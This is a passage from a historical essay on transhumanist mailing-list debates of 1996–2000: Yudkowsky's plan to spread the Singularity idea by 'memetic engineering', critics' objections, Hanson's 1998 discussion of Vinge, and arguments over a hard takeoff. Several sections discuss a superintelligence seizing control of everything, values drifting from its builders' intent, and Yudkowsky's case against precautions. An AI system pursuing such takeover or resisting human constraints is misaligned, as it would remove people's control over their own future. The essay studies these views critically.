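Several of her suggestions were about wording. She thought "subjective years" sounded like something that varied with a person's state of mind, so she wanted a term tied to how much computing a machine did. She noticed that Yudkowsky had called recursive intelligence amplification easy to explain at point 2 but hard at points 11 and 12, and she thought it was easy if one began with chips that connect to the brain and help it calculate or remember. She preferred to say that nanotechnology would "transform" the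 economy, perhaps into one of abundance, since she was sure that economies of some kind would always exist. She objected to his plan to *show* that human society would be replaced, because by his own account nobody knew what would follow the Singularity.

Watson also proposed different factions, "Utopia, Doomsday, and Realism". She wanted doomsday in the middle so that it would not benefit from coming first or last. Her scheme included people who expected neither paradise nor disaster, whom Yudkowsky had left out. But she did not explain what the realists believed, and calling them realists implied that they were right, though people who expected doom also thought they were being realistic.

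Her arrangement was meant to persuade as much as Yudkowsky's was. He put the danger first to hold the reader, while she put it where the reader would be least likely to remember it. She would also have left gray goo out of an introductory letter, because "Alarmism is for missionaries". Yudkowsky was more candid on this point, since one of his reasons for including gray goo was that readers had a right to know.

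Her most serious objection was about safety. She did not want most of humanity to believe that history was about to end. She expected the explanation about the Singularity and nanotechnology to be lost as the idea spread, leaving only the catchphrase, which might lead "some nut, or some group of nuts" to try to kill everybody. She offered no example, and a person willing to do that might not need a slogan. But Yudkowsky had designed the letter so that readers would remember its last line, and he had no way to ensure that they also remembered the fourteen points before it.

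### What Yudkowsky conceded

That afternoon Yudkowsky thanked a correspondent for the only practical advice he had received so far. He quoted the correspondent without giving a name, but it was probably Watson, because the quoted passage continues her earlier advice.

The correspondent told him to replace the idea of an end with "new beginnings", because most people associate endings with grief. He readily accepted this change, the largest of them, and was delighted that somebody was thinking about psychology, though he wondered in passing whether the end of misery ought to be a joy. His remaining worry was that "new beginnings" would make people think of the New Age movement.

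Yudkowsky also conceded the point on uploading. The correspondent wanted him to present it, at most, as an option for those who wanted it, and to keep quiet if he believed that everybody eventually would. Yudkowsky agreed that writers should not discuss disembodied uploading without a good reason. They should praise "upgrading", which would keep people from becoming obsolete, and "nothing should be mentioned to be taken away".

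His beliefs had not changed. In the same message he wrote that he didn't think people were going to have a choice, or that in a sense they would, but by then they would be so intelligent that the correct choice would be obvious. He was prepared to promise that anybody who wanted to keep a physical body "once superintelligent" would undoubtedly be allowed to. The promise did not cover somebody like Watson, who might want to decide before becoming superintelligent.

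One complaint was that people want to be at the helm and not "overrun by a juggernaut". Yudkowsky saw no way round it "without just plain lying", so he proposed to put things nicely: "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination". Whether this is honest depends on who "we" are. He expected ethical Powers to upload and upgrade everybody. If they did, and the upgraded people were still the same people, the sentence would be true. But a reader would take it to mean that ordinary humans would be in charge, which he had just admitted he could not truthfully say.

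So he conceded a good deal about what to tell people but hardly changed his view of what would happen to them. The revised letter would have been gentler but less frank than the first, from which readers would at least have learned that its author expected human society to be replaced.

### "Memetic engineering"

In his reply to the outline, Damien Sullivan asked whether Yudkowsky was trying to reach the masses or technically sophisticated people. He then took Yudkowsky's statement that "our sole goal is that it infect a majority of the human race ASAP" as the answer, and asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would respond.

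The question was sarcastic, but it pointed to a real confusion about whom Yudkowsky needed to persuade. A majority of the human race in 1996 was nearly three billion people. He needed to reassure American voters and politicians to prevent a federal ban on nanotechnology, and he needed programmers, scientists and people with money to bring the Singularity closer. Neither goal required persuading most of humanity, and an argument that suited one audience could easily put off the other.

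Sullivan doubted that the opening arguments would work on the technical audience. The doubling of computer power was easy to understand but also easy to doubt as a predictor, and Leitl had already questioned whether "power" was the right thing to measure. List members did not agree that any intelligence amplification had happened yet, so the argument from recursive amplification was unlikely to convince outsiders.

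Yudkowsky's reply, which Sullivan quoted later that day, was "THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY! THIS IS MEMETIC ENGINEERING!" Yudkowsky thought he might have better luck with the Church of Virus, another mailing list. Sullivan answered that Yudkowsky was missing the point, because the people most worth reaching were the ones most likely to think about what they were told. If they found the first argument silly, he said, they would be less inclined to believe the rest.

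Even someone who cared only about results would have to take this objection seriously. Yudkowsky had put the doubling argument first because it was the easiest to understand, which also makes it the easiest for a critical reader to reject. Sullivan also objected, more simply, that he had "a low-level bias toward truth and honesty". He wrote that lying was best done for material and personal gain in a non-intellectual setting, and neither condition applied here. He added that even if he shared Yudkowsky's idea of the Singularity, he might not want to spread the idea this way, because his own survival could depend on what sort of people set off the Singularity.

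He was a little unfair, since Yudkowsky believed what he proposed to say and had balked at a plain lie. But Yudkowsky would not discuss whether it was true while deciding how to say it. Another correspondent, again probably Watson, suggested that memetic engineering was just sales. Yudkowsky replied that it was almost the same, but "A meme is a self-advertising product." Its designer works on the content as well as the presentation, so that people will remember the idea and pass it on.

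This difference makes Sullivan's worry more serious. A salesman usually has to sell the product as it is, while a memetic engineer can keep changing it until it sells. The product here was a forecast, and any change that makes a forecast more appealing may also make it less accurate. Yudkowsky made this kind of change when he replaced the end of history with new beginnings because of how people feel about endings.

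When his correspondent suggested studying how Hitler's ideas spread, as an example of an exceptionally virulent set of memes, Yudkowsky answered that he knew how they had worked and would not put self-righteousness into the Singularity meme, even if the meme died without it. But if he decided that the idea was going to become self-righteous and spread in that form anyway, he might add enough self-righteousness himself to keep it vigorous and protect it from other kinds of self-righteousness. This resembles vaccination, except that a vaccine's makers can test the dose. Anybody who starts a movement can also predict that it will eventually become self-righteous, so his exception might have applied from the beginning.

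In any case, he had no established discipline of memetic engineering to apply. When his correspondent asked for a reference work, he sent a link to an online lexicon. At the end of December, another subscriber asked what steps and procedures memetic engineering involved. Forste (1996), in *MEMETICS*, advised the subscriber to think of the ideas that had most changed the world for the better, study the people who had argued for them, and copy what had worked. Forste did not believe that anybody could reduce this to a fixed procedure.

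Anders Sandberg had warned the day before that hype produces "memetic antibodies". Hype consists largely of empty promises, so people feel let down and turn against the idea, as some had after the early excitement about the Internet. He suggested almost the opposite of a letter announcing that history would end in 2025. Transhumanists could wait until the prophecies about the millennium had failed, then come into the open and tell people that they had an infinite future.

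### Would it make people act?

Yudkowsky assumed that people who accepted the idea would want to do something about it. Two subscribers disagreed about whether they would in the "Singularity-worship" thread on 5 December. Peter McCluskey found the Singularity one of the most powerful motivators possible. He wrote that the more suddenly electronic minds took over, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and one of hostile ones.

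Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would react the opposite way. Personal responsibility is hard, and the thought that individuals can change the entire future would frighten them, because they or somebody else might get it wrong. They would probably ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

If Sandberg was right, the letter could have led to the bans that Yudkowsky hoped to prevent. McCluskey's evidence was his own reaction and Sandberg's percentage was a guess, so neither had shown much about the public. They could both have been right, since McCluskey was describing one enthusiast and Sandberg nearly everybody else. The remaining 5 per cent might have been enough for a recruiter, but Yudkowsky wanted to persuade a majority of the human race.

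McCluskey had also admitted that the idea made him more complacent in a few areas, such as research on cryonics, though these would not have been among his priorities anyway. Leitl seized on this. "The harm's done, already," he wrote. He thought the Singularity was uncertain and might never come, and that so few scientists worked on freezing and reviving people that one more competent researcher would make a large difference. Somebody who neglected the work because a Singularity was coming might die without a decent procedure. (Leitl was not doing cryonics research himself, and had not signed up to be frozen.)

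The following summer, Yudkowsky (1997) reported in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* that a professor he knew had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and then talked about retiring. Yudkowsky had thought it far-fetched that anybody could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. He now conceded to Sandberg that the idea could lead to passivity, and he asked the list how to present it differently.

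Another reader, Rick Knight, traced his apathy to the essay's ban on speculation. In a message that Dan Clemmensen quoted on 25 August, Knight said he still found the Singularity enticing but felt implicitly forbidden to imagine it, since any dream he had would be dismissed as too small. He wrote that a shop that wants customers has to paint its sign in pretty colours. Watson had made much the same request when she asked to hear how people's lives would be enriched. Yudkowsky could not easily oblige either of them, because he was telling people that they could not picture the Singularity even as he tried to make them want it.

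Sandberg advised him to tell people that their individual choices could influence what kind of Singularity they got. It might lift a small elite and leave everyone else behind, merge everyone into a single mind, or produce an explosion of new kinds of beings. Or people might make no attempt to control it.

This is close to the idea that McCluskey had found motivating and that Sandberg had said would frighten most people. But McCluskey imagined one individual deciding between a friendly future and a hostile one, while Sandberg now described many people each shifting the odds a little, which is less terrifying but also less exciting. Sandberg's advice also conflicts with Yudkowsky's plan to leave everything afterwards to the Powers, because people have no reason to work for a particular kind of Singularity if the outcome is the same whatever they do.

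Two discouraged readers do not show how the public would have reacted. They had read a long essay, which Watson compared to a religious tract mixed with a mathematics thesis, while the form letter was supposed to be short and simple. But they were at least actual readers, and the people in the December 1996 thread were arguing about imagined ones.

### What became of the outline

It is unclear whether anybody ever issued a letter based on the outline. The thread contains no finished version, and on its second day several contributors were discussing Vinge's fiction instead. Michael Lorrey explained at length why the humans in two of the stories seem unaugmented, and Yudkowsky added that no author, Vinge included, can write about beings more intelligent than himself. Yudkowsky wrote in his first message that he had taken the outline from an article he was already working on, so some of the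 material may have appeared elsewhere under his own name.

The discussion also annoyed people who had taken no part in it. Lyle Burkhead, whom Lorrey had begged not to quit the list, borrowed the line about philosophy for the title of his reply, *THIS IS NOT PHILOSOPHY! THIS IS ...*. Burkhead (1996) complained that he found himself among believers who wanted to spread their meme, and said he had "zero interest" in doing so. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, was distressed that talk of the Singularity and of strategies for spreading memes had taken over the list. He thought the appeal of memetics was in creating excellent new ideas, which takes study and experiment.

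On 2 December Yudkowsky wrote that he had been popularising his work only while he felt unable to do it, and that he now expected to stop posting and mostly read. He named two things he had gained from the mailing list: some links about the brain's ability to rewire itself and a set of advertising rules.

*The Spike*, by Damien Broderick, was the book that came closest to doing what Yudkowsky wanted, but it didn't result from the thread. Broderick told the thread on 1 December that he was halfway through the book, and he had written that half before Yudkowsky posted the outline. He and his publisher hoped it would bring the Singularity to a huge general audience, and he thought its title was easier for people without mathematics to grasp than Vinge's term.

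In the thread, half a dozen subscribers discussed over roughly two days what outsiders should be told. It contains no responses from outsiders, so it cannot show whether the public found doomsday instinctive or uploading reassuring. It also doesn't show an agreed policy within the list, because most of those who replied disputed the outline's aims or content.

Yudkowsky was still working on persuasion in January 2000, when he posted ten rules in mock-biblical English in *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Several of them address problems his critics had raised in 1996. He told writers to shock their audience enough to make it feel the future, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". They should begin by offering knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, because people have learned to disapprove of their own wish for immortality and wealth. They should leave most caveats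 out of a short article but publish them on the web, where somebody like Finney could find them.

He came closest to accepting Sullivan's objection in the tenth rule. It requires that what a writer says be true, and that the feelings it produces last once the audience learns the whole story. The compromise of 1996 would have failed that test, because a reader who was pleased to hear about upgrading might feel differently on learning that the writer also expected everybody to give up their bodies and had decided not to mention it.

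## 1996–1998: Neutral and sceptical positions

Yudkowsky's outline for a public letter covered readers who feared doom and readers who might like to upload, but not people who thought the Singularity neither good nor bad in itself. Kennita Watson wanted to add "Realism" but did not explain what a realist believed. The term could cover three different views. Some people thought the outcome would depend on who started the Singularity. Others thought nobody could judge an unforeseeable future. Still others expected great changes, but gradual enough to analyse with ordinary economics and common sense.

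### Who starts it

Damien Sullivan argued on 1 December 1996, during a debate with Yudkowsky about memetic engineering, that it mattered who initiated the Singularity. If Nazi scientists triggered it, Sullivan wrote, everybody would be dead. If paranoid survivalists did, everybody would be dead or "very tightly constrained". If "nice" people did, he might be spared, uploaded, or even made into something greater.

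Sullivan did not believe in Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity, and was only working out what he would want if he did. His examples assume that the founders' attitudes would survive in the minds they created. Yudkowsky denied this, because he expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to drop its original goals and discover the true ones. A machine built by Nazis would therefore end up as ethical as anybody else's. Sullivan did not explain how the founders' attitudes would survive this process, and suggested only that "the ingoing memes might have an effect".

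In 1998 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that since people would build the first superintelligence, or become it, they could influence what it valued. He did not think it would change its most fundamental values just because it was clever. The tendency to "revolt" and choose a worthier goal was, in his view, at most a law of human psychology, which a machine need not share. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. Because a superintelligence could use its advanced technology to make the world conform to its values, Bostrom thought the future might follow one of a small number of "tracks", each ending in a world with as much as possible of whatever its creators had valued.

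Bostrom's argument supports Sullivan's fears better than his hopes. Nazis who got the machine they wanted would cause a disaster. A good outcome would require nice people to get the machine they wanted too, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could leave it with values nobody had intended. He did not discuss how easy that mistake would be to make, but if it was easy, the builders' character would matter much less than their competence.

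"Neutral" is an odd word for this view, because the people who hold it have more reason than most to care who is ahead.

### Judging what nobody can foresee

Hal Finney had made the argument from ignorance the day before Sullivan's post. He wrote that people after the Singularity might or might not have more meaningful lives: "We really can't know." His conclusion followed from "some people's" definition of the Singularity, under which nobody can understand beforehand what comes after. He had not adopted that definition himself, and two years later he argued against part of it.

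Bostrom pointed out that if nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody has any reason to try to bring about a desirable one, because nobody can anticipate what their present actions will lead to. Ignorance would not make people indifferent, however. Someone with a good life might well prefer to wait rather than exchange the known for the unknown, whereas someone who is dying might take the gamble.

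Bostrom had noticed another difficulty in September 1997, when Dan Clemmensen defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, which makes it relative to the observer. Bostrom replied that the Singularity would then not occur for him if he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change was immensely fast and computing power was exploding. Calling the Singularity unknowable therefore means claiming that nobody can find such a prediction, which is a much stronger claim than saying that one has not found one. Critics of Vinge repeatedly attacked the stronger claim in 1998.

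### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one idea for long enough, so he decided to concentrate on the ideas of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. As Hanson (1998) announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, he invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's writings. Thirteen did so. Vinge replied to each, and anyone could join in on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

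Most of the thirteen commenters were already part of the Extropians' circle, so they were not a cross-section of informed opinion. Hanson listed everyone he had invited, and those who sent no comment included I. J. Good, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian. Finney also sent no comment when invited, but he joined the open debate, and some of his posts are among the fifteen by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) that Hanson selected for the web.

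The commenters' objections surprised Vinge. In his experience, people usually doubted that anyone could make a machine as intelligent as a human. These commenters mostly accepted that it was possible, but questioned how fast things would change afterwards and whether the result would be unknowable.

### How fast

On the second day of the open debate, Hanson reduced the disagreement to timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might well appear within a billion years, and that the world of such machines was very hard to envision now. Hanson wrote that Vinge's position was radical because it compressed into a few years what others would allow to happen over a billion.

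Hanson's main objection depends on the difference between a jump in output and a faster rate of growth. A cleverer or faster mind lowers the cost of certain kinds of work once, but an explosion requires each jump to bring the next one sooner. If machines of this kind doubled the output of an economy growing at 3 per cent a year, the economy would jump about 23 years ahead but might then keep growing at 3 per cent.

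He doubted that this would happen, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Students get better at learning as they learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so further schooling eventually becomes less valuable. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen a great deal during the century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made engineers much more capable, yet chips had not improved any faster, because they had become harder to design.

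These examples are good evidence about people who learn more or get better tools, but weaker evidence about minds that can alter their own basic design, since no student or engineer has been able to do that. Vinge had no examples of such minds either. When Bostrom discussed the speed of change, Vinge answered with his 1993 analogy to natural selection.

Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he saw two problems. Human brains had run at the same speed for the last hundred thousand years, yet progress had accelerated enormously until about a century ago. Since then, computer processors had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

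Finney thought computing power might have to pass a threshold before it made much difference. Computers could have had little effect so far because their total power was still so small compared with that of all human brains. If it kept growing, it would overtake the human total within a few decades. It could then reach thousands, millions and billions of times that total, and if computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, their ability to solve problems might grow in proportion. He also pointed out that computers would run simulations faster than people could, and that these would be larger and more detailed than anything a person could imagine.

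Hanson replied that even if all this was right, the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough to meet Vinge's definition. But growth at that rate would be a huge change for most people living through it, whether or not it met the definition. The economy would be thirty-two times larger after a decade, whereas at 3 per cent a year it would grow by about a third.

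Hanson did not rule out explosive growth. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) distinguished two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for consuming now limits the return on investment. In the fast mode, the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson thought historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode around 2150, unless a new technology made investment much more profitable sooner. Vinge's dates were 2005 to 2030.

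Near the end of the debate Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's argument from the doubling of computer power, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He asked why, if the speed of progress depends on how much thinking humanity does, the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion when the world's population tripled after 1930. If it depends on how much thinking goes into computer research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and he did not think anybody expected that.

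Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the doubling series as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He wrote that he believed in the Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He thought he could have a machine of more than human ability running within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Yudkowsky was nineteen and had built nothing of the kind, so his forecast was evidence of little beyond his confidence.

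### From one mind to the whole world

Vinge assumed that superintelligence would follow soon after machines reached the human level, and that it would transform the world within weeks of its arrival. Max More doubted both assumptions, on separate grounds.

Max More doubted that there would be a quick jump to superintelligence. He pointed out that the world already contains a great many human-level minds, some of which study intelligence for a living, and they have not made themselves much smarter. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. A single machine might think faster than a single person, but people can also get through a lot of thinking by dividing it up. He thought progress required better ideas about intelligence, so enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

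More's argument overlooks an advantage that machines would have. A program that designs programs could change a copy of itself and test whether the copy did better, as often as its computer allowed, whereas a psychologist cannot do this with her own brain. More could still reply that trying things at random is slow, and that knowing what to change requires good ideas.

His doubts about a transformation within weeks were more convincing. A superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, would have to wait for experiments, and would mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around them. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world in which mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived first, since a superintelligence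 could then build things quickly by itself. But Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, in which case the wait for it might be short.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought most of humanity would not take part. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Without friction, an oscillator pushed exactly in time with its own motion would swing wider without limit, but friction keeps the swing finite. Benford expected equipment and power failures to act like friction. Anyone who did get ahead would still need physical supplies and protection from everyone else's envy.

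Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite and said he had never meant it would. He disagreed that the new minds would depend on those they left behind, because he thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. The physicist Michael Nielsen was also unpersuaded by Benford's claim about friction, since interruptions may be temporary and the rest of humanity might follow later. But Nielsen found the claim useful for separating the time an individual needs to pass through the Singularity from the time a large group needs. He thought the two might have little to do with each other, so anyone who claimed that both were short had to argue for each.

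Anders Sandberg asked whether a small group could pull permanently ahead of everyone else. The first users of a new technology gain an advantage in getting the next one, which tends to widen differences, but trade, publication and imitation narrow them. Mobile phones in Sweden, for example, had gone from a luxury for the rich to something a sizeable share of the population owned. He also thought that advanced development required specialists in so many fields that a small group would lack some of them, and that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own indefinitely was probably somewhere between a small nation and the entire world economy in size.

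Sandberg wrote that a technology could give its owner control over everyone only if no other technology could stop it and people could not escape it simply by hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent rivals' attempts to develop anything similar, and be willing to use the technology even if desperate people struck back irrationally. The United States had not met these conditions with nuclear weapons. He thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were unlikely to meet them, because other groups would have prototypes too. His argument is persuasive if the leader is only months ahead and months don't matter much, but the prototypes would not help if Yudkowsky was right about how much an hour could matter.

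Vinge offered More and Hanson little proof, and instead described a future in which even they had conceded him too much. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why human-level machines had never arrived. They would blame "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If the best software for a computer with a million units of power scores 6, the best software for a computer a thousand times more powerful would score only 9. Vinge did not claim this was true and admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. He suggested watching for very large systems developed by unpredictable, biological methods as a sign that engineers were escaping the limit. In ten or fifteen years, he said, such systems might best be described in animal terms.

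On 15 September he ranked the possibilities. He thought the most likely was a very "hard takeoff", meaning an extremely rapid transition, arising from a network of many small processors. The second was that no Singularity would happen because nobody learned to manage complicated software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into one global organism. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer". He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments, with two states spying on each other's programmes and taking very big chances in the final hours.

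Hanson had asked for a different analysis. On 16 September he wrote "O.K. Uncle" and conceded that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough for a focused discussion. Vinge's definition seemed to him to mean "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with dramatic opinions about dates and speed that Vinge would not defend. Hanson's complaint is fair about speed, where Vinge offered analogies and bets. But Vinge had warned in his replies that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, and he regarded the hard takeoff as one scenario among several.

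### Insects and posthumans

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans, the beings that would succeed humans, to goldfish trying to understand people. The list also had a version with insects, which Finney (1998) examined in a post he sent in July and again on 7 September. According to this version, posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, so people will understand nothing about posthumans, just as insects understand nothing about human society.

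Finney objects that insects probably understand nothing. They may not even be conscious, and may be more like robots programmed by evolution. Their failure to understand people is therefore no evidence that people are especially hard to understand. The analogy would support the conclusion only if insects had some ability that worked elsewhere but failed when they dealt with humans.

Insects' instincts contain a kind of model of the world. A butterfly's, for example, take it to flowers, keep it away from predators and make it rest when it needs to. Finney thought this model also worked fairly well for people, judged by the few things it covers. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, which is the right policy because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better, thriving among humans, often to people's detriment.

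He concluded that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to appreciating their thoughts.

Finney's argument succeeds against the claim that posthumans are completely unknowable. That claim rested mainly on the analogy, and he showed that the analogy supports the opposite conclusion when stated carefully. But his examples are less reassuring than they seem. Butterflies avoid humans because, over a very long time, birds and other animals ate the ones that didn't avoid large moving things. People would meet posthumans for the first time without having gone through any similar selection, though unlike butterflies they can reason about things they haven't met before.

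The insects' model also leaves out the human actions that matter most to them. A butterfly can dodge a net, but it cannot anticipate that somebody will plough the meadow or build houses on it. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, died out in the 1940s after the city had spread over most of the dunes. This example is not Finney's, whose insects all survived. People might similarly be right about much of what posthumans do and still miss a project that kills them.

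Hanson saw no reason to accept the ranking behind the comparison, in which all creatures sit on a single scale of intelligence and each is baffled by anything much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot form abstract ideas, whereas language lets people form such ideas and explain to one another things that none of them would have thought of. A group may also be able to hold an idea too complicated for one person, just as groups already run systems that no individual fully understands. Hanson saw "a fog of possibilities" ahead, not a wall. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others not to try.

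Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, people could sensibly say that Clinton was very likely to beat Dole, though the result was not certain. Predicting means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others, and physics already allows this for posthumans. They will almost certainly be unable to send signals faster than light or build a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Researchers proved the second limit in 1982 from facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so there may be other limits that nobody has noticed yet. Nielsen admitted that these limits were "arguably not so interesting", and was unsure whether anybody could say much about a posthuman society.

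In July 1998, a list member distinguished failing to predict what will happen from failing to imagine it. People in 1798 could not have predicted 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already imagined something like cryonics. Vinge claimed that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that the gap would be too wide. He still supported the strong claim, but increasingly found Hanson's view plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but have extraordinarily good intuition, supplied by vast processes it was not aware of. He still found the milder claim, that progress would be less understandable than in the past, very credible. When the open debate began, Hanson replied that he found it hard to object much to that version.

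### What economics and selection could predict

Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be one of the simple things people could get right about posthumans. Hanson had used it in his essay on uploads to predict that the minds keenest to copy themselves would take over. Nobody needs to know what such minds are thinking to make that prediction. The same is true of market prices, which one subscriber proposed as a way to judge an intelligence greater than one's own. On this view, smarter creatures are the ones whose labour earns higher pay.

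Predictions of this kind can hold despite a great deal of ignorance, but only if there are many separate competitors. Bostrom agreed that economic rationality would make some behaviour predictable if there were several independent agents, but he suspected there might not be. A single superintelligence in control of everything would face no competition, so its behaviour could not be predicted from selection. In that case, Bostrom based his predictions on the values its creators gave it. He also predicted that it would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, since more matter would help with almost any goal.

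Vinge raised the different problem that if posthuman minds constantly merge, divide and share their contents, it becomes unclear what to count as a competitor or a copy. Sullivan thought this had already happened and that economics could still handle it. In a post of 13 September he compared Vinge's fluid minds to Silicon Valley companies, which form, merge, dissolve and recycle their people. He argued that firms could already count as superhuman in what they make, since no individual fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the Singularity had either happened or was under way. He suggested that even if humanity dissolved into a soup of thinking abilities, an economist might record only a modest rise in national product.

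That joke also shows how little people might learn from economics about what they most want to know. Hanson could use his methods to predict wages, growth and which minds would multiply, but whether those minds would leave anybody else alive is a separate question.

### Whether the result would be good

Only two of the thirteen commenters clearly thought the Singularity would be good. Yudkowsky answered the question "Yes", but warned that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He admitted that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong". Damien Broderick looked forward to lives without imposed death. He compared people who asked what they would do with endless time to slaves who asked what they would do with freedom.

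Three writers thought a Singularity could turn out well or badly. Bostrom thought the outcome depended entirely on the creators' values. The novelist David Brin believed a Singularity was very likely, partly because he found the alternative "too awful to accept", though that is a reason to hope for one rather than to expect one. He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. But he wanted people to argue about which kind of Singularity was desirable, and he disliked the idea of a single great mind that absorbed everybody and thought one thought at a time. Alexander Chislenko, who doubted that there would be a single moment of transition, hoped for a free market of cooperating minds and feared a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg". He urged people to do research that would make the better outcome possible.

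The other eight gave no verdict. Benford, Hanson, Nielsen, Sullivan and Mitchell Porter, who proposed a systematic table of scenarios, wrote about whether and how the Singularity would happen. Peter McCluskey commented briefly on finding a less apocalyptic name. More looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but did not say what one would do for anyone else. Sandberg worried about inequality between groups but did not judge the Singularity as a whole. Their silence is weak evidence of neutrality, because Hanson had asked for comments on Vinge's concept and some of them had expressed strong opinions elsewhere. None of the thirteen argued that disaster was the most likely result.

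The balance of opinion looks different in a 2013 reprint of the discussion, which includes eight of the thirteen contributors. It leaves out Yudkowsky, the most emphatic advocate, along with Benford, McCluskey, Porter and Sullivan.

Vinge wrote that a Singularity did not, unfortunately, rule out the destruction of humanity. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comments but distrusted the feeling, because many of history's most persuasive ideologies, true or not, had also claimed to be good and inevitable. Yet the essay he attached to his replies, written for a British science fiction convention in 1996, was hopeful. In it he wrote that people fear posthumans because they remember how humans treat animals, and he offered bacteria and corporations as better models. Bacteria swap genes across species, and when a company fails, its staff usually survive and take what they know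 elsewhere, so much of what the losers had learned remains in use. Posthuman minds might compete in the same way, but they would then lose any lasting sense of where one self ends and another begins.

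## 1998–2000: Acceleration as a race against nanotechnology war

In 1996 Yudkowsky had promised people a reward for hurrying the Singularity, because he expected ethical Powers to upgrade everybody. On 7 September 1998, the second day of the debate on Vinge, he withdrew the promise but still wanted to hurry. In "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", he wrote that he distrusted his old forecast because it had suited him so well. He had grown up wanting to build his own planet and to walk, uploaded, through his favourite fictional worlds. The Singularity had replaced those dreams, but in his forecast he still survived, as a Power. He thought a good philosophy should contradict the person who holds it, so he made himself accept that the only reward might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race.

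He still favoured going ahead because some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction. "Why push it off, even if we could?" he asked. One reason to wait is that the generations in between would get to live. Another is that a later generation might know better how to build a mind that spares people. To rule out waiting, he had to show that it was dangerous in itself, which he argued over the next few months.

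### Bostrom asks for precautions

In December 1998 Nick Bostrom told him that a superintelligence might recognise what was good without being moved to do it, as some very intelligent but wicked people do. Bostrom wanted the builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for. He accepted "sooner is better" only as a rule of thumb.

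Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought any mistake in the builders' values would either cancel out or grow, and that one that grew could lead to something worse than death. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for ever and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers, and gave a 1 per cent chance that constraining it could bring paradise instead of extermination. He thought delay was always harmful, though how harmful depended on circumstances.

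His example is a good argument against a crude rule but not against precautions, since finding the flaw in a definition takes time. He also compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop and that would run them over if they tried to slow it. But the next day, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that the Singularity "surely isn't inevitable", because one nuclear war could postpone it for hundreds of years. These remarks are consistent if a war could delay the Singularity and a deliberate policy could not. He did not show this, and only asserted that trying to slow progress "will get us all killed".

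Another subscriber, Zenarchy (1998), objected that a superintelligence had no sane value to its builders if they could not control it, and asked why they were rushing to build it. By March 1999 Yudkowsky had an answer that did not depend on admiring intelligence for its own sake. He thought a nanotechnology war would kill everybody first.

### The argument of March 1999

A subscriber who signed himself den Otter, and who disagreed with almost all of it, quoted the main claims and figures in his reply of 25 March. Yudkowsky filled in the reasoning in a long strategy document that he published the following January (Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*). Together they give this argument:

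1. Nanotechnology will probably lead to war. Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses at top speed, keep it from everyone else, and use it immediately for blackmail or attack. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that had made a war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lacked them.
2. Such a war could kill everybody. He considered it far more likely, and far more deadly, than an accidental outbreak of gray goo.
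3. The weapons may well come before seed AI, his term for an artificial intelligence designed to improve its own design.
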